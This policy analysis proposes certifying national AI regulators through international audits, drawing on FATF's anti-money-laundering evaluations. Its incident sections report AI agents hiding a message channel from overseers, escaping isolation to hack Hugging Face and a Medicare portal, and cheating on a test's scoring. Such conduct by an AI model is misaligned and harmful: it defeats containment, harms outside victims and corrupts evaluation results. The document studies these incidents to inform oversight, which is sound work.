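Nearly half of the replies from incorporation services (48%) did not ask for the required identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the standard much more often than firms in rich OECD countries such as the United States and Britain, and firms in developing countries also did better than those in rich ones. American incorporation services were among the worst in the world. Reminding firms of the rules didn't make them more likely to ask for identification, but offering them extra money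 made them less likely to.

The ranking of countries is less certain than the findings about the wording of emails, because the researchers could not assign countries at random. A firm might also have asked for documents later, after the emails stopped. However, these problems would have to affect American and British firms much more than firms elsewhere to explain such a large gap.

Tax havens probably did better than the United States partly because many of them license these firms and can close them down. Some adopted strict rules after FATF began naming and threatening them in 2000. Havens also have more to lose from a bad reputation, because company registration is a large share of their economies. Both explanations fit the model, since each gives a haven a higher expected loss than the United States. The American firms mostly broke no US law, because the United States hadn't required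 them to check. An auditor who examined only the firms would have missed that the US government had helped write FATF's standard and then not applied it.

### Eighteen days without two models

In June 2026, the US government ordered that foreign nationals be cut off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led to an 18-day shutdown of both models. This showed that the United States holds similar leverage in AI, since foreign customers lost access and their own governments had no power to lift the order. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could review it.

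A foreign government could not have done the same to American users. The European Union could bar Anthropic from selling in Europe, which would cost the company money, but Americans could still use its models. China has comparable power over services that run on Chinese companies' servers. It has less power over Chinese models already downloaded, because nobody can recall those copies. A country that fears another shutdown could therefore keep a downloaded model in reserve, even if it preferred a better American one for daily use.

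The episode is limited evidence about certification. The US government was reacting to a security report, not punishing countries with weak regulators. Many customers could switch to another company's model, so 18 days without two models probably harmed them much less than a general cutoff would. If American governments used this power often, other countries would spend more on alternatives, and *L* would fall.

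The order also hurt the United States, because American users lost access too. Anthropic could not reliably identify foreign users, so the government could not cut them off without disturbing Americans. Companies may close this gap with better identity checks, which would make a threat to cut off foreigners more credible because carrying it out would do less harm to Americans.

### Audits in exchange for audits

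A leading power might accept audits if its main rival accepted them too. *C* is high for the frontier power on the assumption that it slows down while the rival doesn't. If both adopted the same rules, the frontier power would keep most of its lead. Suppose *C* then fell from $90 billion to $10 billion. The expected penalty of $3 billion would still be too small to secure compliance on its own, but the frontier power would also gain from knowing that auditors were checking the rival's most dangerous models. If it valued that at more than $7 billion a year, it would comply without a stronger outside threat.

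Rivals have made such bargains before. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their medium-range missiles and let each other's inspectors count the missiles on site and watch their destruction. An IAIO auditor would see a regulator's files but not a secret military project. American and Chinese officials might therefore doubt that they could learn much about what the other country's developers were doing from a good report on its regulator, and each side would then have less reason to hold back.

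FATF, whose members include the United States and China, shows that large powers will at least let others examine them. Assessors visited the United States from 9 to 27 March 2026, and the American government accepted a public report with two of the lowest possible ratings. In return, it takes part in judging other countries, and it used that position in 2018 to get Pakistan listed. But it undid the reform that had earned it a better rating, so a country that accepts audits in such a bargain may not follow the auditors' advice. An AI agreement would require each power to be willing to suspend its own restraint if its rival ignored a bad report. That threat could work, but carrying it out would leave both countries' developers less supervised than before.

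### European customers and American campaigners

The European Union can raise *L* for American AI companies because few of them would want to lose its market. It can also fine developers and demand test results under its AI Act. A company that has to run a test for European customers may find it cheapest to apply the test everywhere, so European law can change what companies do in California without any decision by the US government.

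This gives the EU real influence over developers, but less over the American government. The EU can regulate a company's conduct in Europe without judging the American regulatory system as a whole. If it decertified the United States, European firms would have to replace many of the models they use, and Washington could respond with tariffs or limits on chip exports. The EU's *K* would be much higher than if it fined one company. Its market therefore supports the case for enforcing rules against firms more than the case for certifying states.

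Groups inside a leading power can also use a bad report to press for change, even if other countries are unwilling to impose penalties. The FACT Coalition, an American alliance that campaigns for financial transparency, tells the public why FATF's evaluation matters to the United States. Such campaigners could point to FATF's 2016 findings while Congress was considering the Corporate Transparency Act. The law shows that international criticism can contribute to reform even in a country that has little to fear from a listing.

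Such a reform can be fragile. American companies had been reporting their owners for less than 15 months when FinCEN exempted them. Opponents of the rule also had domestic arguments, including privacy and the burden on small businesses. The government could even use FATF's latest report in its favour. Pycraft notes that in November, before the report came out, the Treasury announced that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system. The IAIO's yes-or-no certificate would be harder to present this way.

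### Would certification protect the leaders' position?

Countries without frontier developers could reasonably suspect that certification would keep them behind. The leading states have the most experience with AI, so they would probably base the standards on what their own regulators already do. Newcomers would have to pay to catch up, and would lose access to chips if they failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has caused lasting resentment for a related reason, because it allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members.

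Some legislators already object, in a declaration calling for UN negotiations, that countries without major AI laboratories are putting AI into public services with no influence over how companies build or release it. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, observes that international discussions have paid more attention to AI's dangers than to its benefits. It suggests that this may be because prominent initiatives include too few policymakers from the Global South, where debate has focused more on development.

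Poorer countries also have good reasons to want AI rules. A cyberattack or an engineered disease can reach a country that has no AI industry, so that country benefits if someone tests the models that could help cause one. Refusing certification wouldn't necessarily get it more chips, because the United States already decides which countries may buy them, often on grounds harder to predict than those of an audit.

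However, this defence works only if the rules apply where the most dangerous models are. If Kenya has to hire inspectors while the United States can ignore a failed audit, Kenya pays for a system that does little to protect it from American models, so the objection is about safety as well as fairness.

### Votes, money and access

Voting rules could give dependent states more influence over the standards. Giving each country one vote would put them in control, but the leading powers might then refuse to join, while weighting votes by AI capacity would leave those powers in control. The fund that pays for developing countries' work under the Montreal Protocol divides its 14 committee seats equally between developed and developing countries, and a contested decision needs a majority in both groups. An AI body could use the same rule to stop either group from imposing standards on the other.

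A double majority would be less useful for punishing a leading power. If withdrawing a certificate required one, a handful of advanced states could block the withdrawal of an ally's certificate. The founding agreement could bar a country from voting on its own case, but its allies would still vote. It might be better to let an independent panel's finding take effect unless majorities in both groups voted to overturn it. Leading powers would resist that rule when negotiating the agreement, because it would remove much of the protection their position gives them.

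Aid reduces *C*, and it matters most for states that have little to lose from exclusion. Suppose a poor country would lose $10 million a year if others cut it off, has a 50% chance of being caught and punished, and would need $20 million a year to run an adequate regulator. Its expected loss from not complying is $5 million a year, which isn't enough to make it comply. With $16 million a year in aid, its own cost falls to $4 million and it has reason to comply. The larger chip importer in the earlier example would comply without help, so aid would mainly change who paid. Wealthy countries could fairly pay part of the importer's cost, because its inspectors would make them safer too.

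FATF's tailored assessments for low-capacity countries are a small step in this direction. An AI body would need to provide more aid, because a country can't learn to test frontier models from a manual. The country would need computing power, access to models and experienced staff, and staff trained with the aid might leave for better-paid jobs at AI companies.

Shared access would reward dependent states for passing the audit. Certified countries could receive guaranteed computing time for public research, or lower prices for AI services in schools and hospitals. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons received a similar promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology, but many later complained that suppliers' export controls had weakened that promise. An AI agreement should therefore state how much access a certificate brings and who pays for it.

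Certification could also limit sudden shutdowns. A leading power could promise not to suspend a certified country's access to a model without notice, written reasons and a quick review, except in an emergency. It would then have to justify any claim of an emergency, which nobody could make the US government do in June. Countries that run public services on American models would value this promise highly. For the same reason, Washington would lose leverage by making it, and would probably ask for something substantial in return, such as strict controls on the resale of chips.

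## Whether certification can enforce capability and use rules

Even a state with good reason to pass its audit has to get developers and users to obey its rules, and they may not. The state enacts the rules, its regulator applies them, and an auditor later examines a sample of the regulator's work.

An auditor who samples a regulator's files may miss a lot. If the regulator made 200 decisions last year and got five of them badly wrong, an auditor who reads 20 files at random has about a 59% chance of seeing none of the five. Choosing the riskiest files instead would make the auditor more likely to find one. But if a developer never declared a model, the regulator has no file on it for the auditor to read.

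### Where a violation can escape

The table shows two rules at each stage from the law to the audit. The capability rule forbids developers from releasing a powerful model without testing it. The use rule forbids anyone from using AI for certain activities, such as making a biological weapon.

| Step | No release without testing | No AI help with a banned activity |
|---|---|---|
| The state enacts the rule | The law may not cover a model that is still in training or that only the company's staff use | The law may exempt the army, the police or the intelligence services |
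| The regulator applies it | Officials may accept a weak test or set the danger threshold too high | Officials see very few uses, and may hear of one only after it has done harm |
| The developer or user obeys it | The developer may test one version and release another | The user may lie about the purpose, split the work into harmless-looking questions, or run a downloaded model |
| The auditor samples the work | A file can describe a test well even if the test missed the danger | A short list of cases may mean that violations are rare or that nobody looks for them |

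A regulator can also apply a rule exactly as written and still miss a serious event. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California did not think the July attack on Hugging Face met the reporting threshold in SB 53, its frontier AI law. An auditor who checked only whether officials had followed SB 53 would have found nothing wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and lets government bodies verify the companies' claims. It recommends ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

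A use rule is harder to enforce than a capability rule because so many people could break it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can read what customers ask and refuse to answer. The regulator sees hardly any of these exchanges, so it has to rely on the company to notice violations. The auditor then has to judge how well the regulator checks the company. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say it is difficult to monitor every copy of a model, because someone would have to know about all of the model's uses. They suggest keeping the model's weights inside a secure data centre and watching the data centre closely. This is impossible once the developer has published the weights.

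### Illicit money as a test of a use rule

Rules against money laundering work similarly. People may use a bank for almost anything except moving the proceeds of crime, and the bank has to detect when they do that. FATF and its regional partners have evaluated countries on these rules since the 1990s, so the share of illicit money that the authorities stop gives some idea of how well certification could enforce a use rule on AI.

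In the best-known estimate, *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows Resulting from Drug Trafficking and Other Transnational Organized Crimes*, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (2011) calculated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009. It estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of such money, and probably about 0.2%. Europol (2016), in *Does Crime Still Pay?*, found that authorities in the European Union froze or seized 2.2% of estimated criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, puts the effect of anti-money-laundering policy on criminal finances worldwide at less than 0.1%.

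These figures are rough, because nobody can observe how much money criminals launder, and countries count seizures differently. The UN's estimate of laundered money ranged from 2.1% to 4% of world GDP. But an error of that size would not change the conclusion. For the true figure to be 20% rather than the UN's 0.2%, criminals would have had to launder about $16 billion instead of $1.6 trillion.

A better objection is that seizures don't measure everything the rules achieve, since the rules may lead some criminals to give up or pay more to hide their money. The UN and Europol figures also come mostly from before FATF began rating results, so they mainly reflect a system that assessed laws rather than results. Even so, the figures make it hard to believe that evaluating governments is enough to stop most violations of a use rule.

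An AI company can read the requests it receives, whereas a bank may see that a customer sent $9,000 abroad without knowing why. Companies that host models might therefore stop far more than 1% of banned requests. But under some AI rules they would have to stop nearly all of them, since one successful request for help with a pathogen could lead to a great many deaths. When someone runs a downloaded model, no company sees the requests, much as no bank sees a payment made in cash.

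### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company did not plan to release, so a rule on releases would not have covered that model.

The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. On 12 May one of them left a note for others on a server that stored software packages, and the agents gradually came to use the server as a message board. By 26 May an agent had also used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the messaging and the internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The server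 failed on 4 July. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it without understanding how the agents were using it, and testing resumed. By 8 July agents were online again, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's computers.

A certified regulator might have prevented the attack if its rules for dangerous tests had already required OpenAI to prove that its test computers were isolated and to end any test in which an agent got online. If OpenAI had obeyed, the tests would have stopped in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. But such rules would have had to cover internal research, which few governments regulate.

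The regulator would probably have needed a report from OpenAI to detect the attack, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand what the message board meant. A duty to report every unauthorised connection to the internet would have given the regulator an earlier chance to detect it. That duty would also have produced many minor reports, and officials would have had to identify the serious ones, a judgement that OpenAI's own staff got wrong on 27 June. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

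Legal powers would have helped most with the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents, but only their behaviour from 7 to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They still learned a good deal. Greenblatt (2026) writes in the same report that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. But the dates OpenAI chose left out the warnings of May and June, when a different decision could have prevented the attack.

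METR wants independent investigations to look further back, for example to check whether earlier training had rewarded this behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A regulator could set the dates itself and demand the records.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used such powers, though slowly. He subpoenaed OpenAI ten weeks after it admitted its role in the attacks, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. On 16 November he filed the first state lawsuit over them, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The complaint says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had made only 27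 incidents public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* explains that the larger number does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

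### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

Emails and text messages that the government released to parliament show how long the news took to travel. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates:

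| What had happened so far | Period in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had broken in, but OpenAI had not recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI had recorded the breach but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI had emailed the agency that runs Medicare, but Australia's AI Safety Institute did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

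Certifying Australia's regulator would have made no difference to the first 83 days, because OpenAI trained and ran the agent abroad. A certified American regulator could have required OpenAI to tell victims within 72 hours of finding a breach. OpenAI would then have had to write to Australia by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But the 72 hours would have started only when OpenAI found the breach, which it did while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs.

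Auditors of regulators can easily find the kind of failure that occurred in the last nine days. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody read the email until the next day. Officials later rated the incident "low" in impact. The institute heard about it only after someone in a minister's office asked whether anyone had told the institute. Months earlier, an auditor could have asked who would inform the institute of an AI incident and sent a test message to see whether it arrived.

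An audit of the AI regulator would probably not have found the weakness in the portal, because other agencies look after government websites. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Australia is now considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

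### Secret projects, favoured companies and downloads

Both incidents came to light because private companies disclosed them. A military laboratory whose AI agent broke into a foreign network might have orders to keep quiet, and the victim might blame an ordinary hacker. The civilian regulator would not know about the break-in, so its records could show no violations. The IAIO would not cover military projects either, so a state could keep its certificate while its army did what the certificate was supposed to prevent.

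A regulator may also know about a violation and choose to protect the developer. California has a strong reason to do this. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, so such protection is not inevitable. However, the attorney general, who answers to voters rather than to the governor, brought the suit under general laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance. An auditor who looked only at the specialised AI regulator could miss such an independent check, or credit the regulator with another office's enforcement.

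Downloadable models are a problem even if the regulator is honest. Suppose a certified state approves a model for release after careful tests, and a group in an uncertified state downloads it, trains it to ignore its safeguards and uses it for hacking. The first state's regulator cannot recall the model, and the second state's may not care. The first regulator's only chance to prevent this is to test the model with its safeguards removed before approving its release. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Regulators may therefore have to forbid developers from publishing some models, but developers in uncertified states could still publish similar ones.

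### How quickly an audit goes out of date

Audits take months to plan, and AI models can change a great deal in the meantime. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months. After *m* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(*m*/4).

If the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold in one year and 512-fold in three. Models that could do tasks that take a person one hour when the auditors visited could then do 8-hour tasks a year later. After three years they could do 512-hour tasks, which would take a person about 13 working weeks.

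The larger number is doubtful, partly because it depends heavily on the doubling time. If that were six months instead of four, growth would be 4-fold in a year and 64-fold in three, so the three-year figure would be eight times too high. METR's conflicting estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol also make the recent trend uncertain. Progress could slow if developers ran short of chips, electricity or money, or speed up if AI took over more of the research. Most of METR's tasks are about software, so they don't show how fast models are improving at biology. Over FATF's six-year cycle, the formula would give more than 260,000-fold growth, which is too unreliable a figure to use for planning.

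The case for frequent audits doesn't depend on the exact rate. Even with a doubling time of eight months, the length would nearly triple in a year, and a regulator's tests could miss abilities that models had gained since the last audit. Audit findings on the regulator's legal powers and independence would stay useful for longer, so auditors could inspect those every few years and check its testing methods several times a year.

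The volume of activity is also a problem. Kwon's company is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for incidents like the Medicare breach, using about 7,000 specialised chips. A national regulator could not read that many records by hand, so it would need its own AI tools and people who could tell when those tools were wrong. The state legislators who wrote the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois doubt that governments can keep up. In September they asked the leading companies to agree on a pace of development that third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

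### What checks on computation can add

Technical checks could give auditors some evidence that doesn't come from the regulator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of evidence about what happens in large data centres. Chips could keep secure records of their work, devices could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure signs of activity such as power use. Inspectors could also draw on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

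These methods would be especially useful for confirming that a developer tested the same model it released. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected part of the chip, which could confirm that the model's code and weights match those in use. Neither side would have to reveal its secrets to the other. This could prevent one way of evading a capability rule, but the test might still fail to reveal what the model can do.

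Most of the technology is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could bypass the chip features and external devices until researchers solve several hard problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports estimates that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. It also finds that EU and US rules that depend on computation have so far relied on companies' self-reported figures.

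Undeclared computers are harder still to find, especially at small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a search by the research group Epoch AI that located the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it traced 15.7 million to an owner. The search looked only for large sites, so inspectors with legal powers could find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the IAIO proposal's example of a licensing threshold, in about three days. Training a frontier model with a hundred times as much computation would take them most of a year, which would give inspectors more time to find them.

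Even perfect monitoring of chips would leave much of the problem unsolved. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for months, which excludes the misuse of a finished model on a few chips. They also warn that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. In July, OpenAI's agents were running in a test that the company had started, so an inspector comparing the chips' work with OpenAI's declarations would probably have seen a legitimate evaluation. The inspector would have had to read what the agents were doing to notice the attack.

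### Four possible remedies

The IAIO could audit a regulator soon after a serious incident instead of waiting for the next scheduled visit. The auditors would know which files to request, and could publish the basic facts within weeks and leave the technical causes for later. ICAO has a comparable procedure for urgent cases, called a significant safety concern, but it mostly applies to companies already in operation.

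A developer and its regulator would have more reason to hide an incident if reporting it brought in foreign auditors. The IAIO could reduce this risk by penalising late reports more than the incidents themselves, and by letting the victim's government request an audit, so that one could sometimes start without the developer's help. The Hindustan Times notes that some breakouts of AI agents became public only after independent researchers found them.

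Rapid suspension would limit the harm from a violation that someone has noticed. The American order of June 2026 showed that a government can get a company to switch off hosted models, but during a test even a quick order may come too late. California's complaint describes an agent that escaped from a training environment on 20 September. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. A regulator could hardly have heard about the escape and issued an order in that time, but it could have required an automatic stop beforehand and tested whether the stop worked. The IAIO's auditors could then check the test results or watch a test.

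Protected whistleblowers could help with secret projects and favoured companies, where the official files are least useful. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but of uncertain effectiveness. If *n* people know about a violation and each independently has a chance *q* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each person who knows of a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. In practice their decisions aren't independent, because loyalty to the team or fear of a security law discourages all of them at once. Staff must also realise that they have seen a violation. A member of the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages in May might not have thought them worth reporting. The IAIO would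 need its own confidential channel for reports about regulators, since a regulator that shields a company might give it the whistleblower's name. The IAIO could promise whistleblowers secrecy, but national law would have to protect them from prosecution.

Unannounced visits would make it harder to stage compliance for the auditors. Six of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, which a state can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation. At a regulator's office, inspectors could check whether the testers named in the documents work there and what they are testing. At a data centre, they could count chips and copy logs. But a developer can delete a file or move a model to another country before the inspectors get in, so visits would work better if the law also required companies to keep records they could not alter.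 Governments would have to let inspectors past the "firewall" that keeps the IAIO away from developers' secrets, and the governments with the most advanced developers would be the most reluctant to agree.
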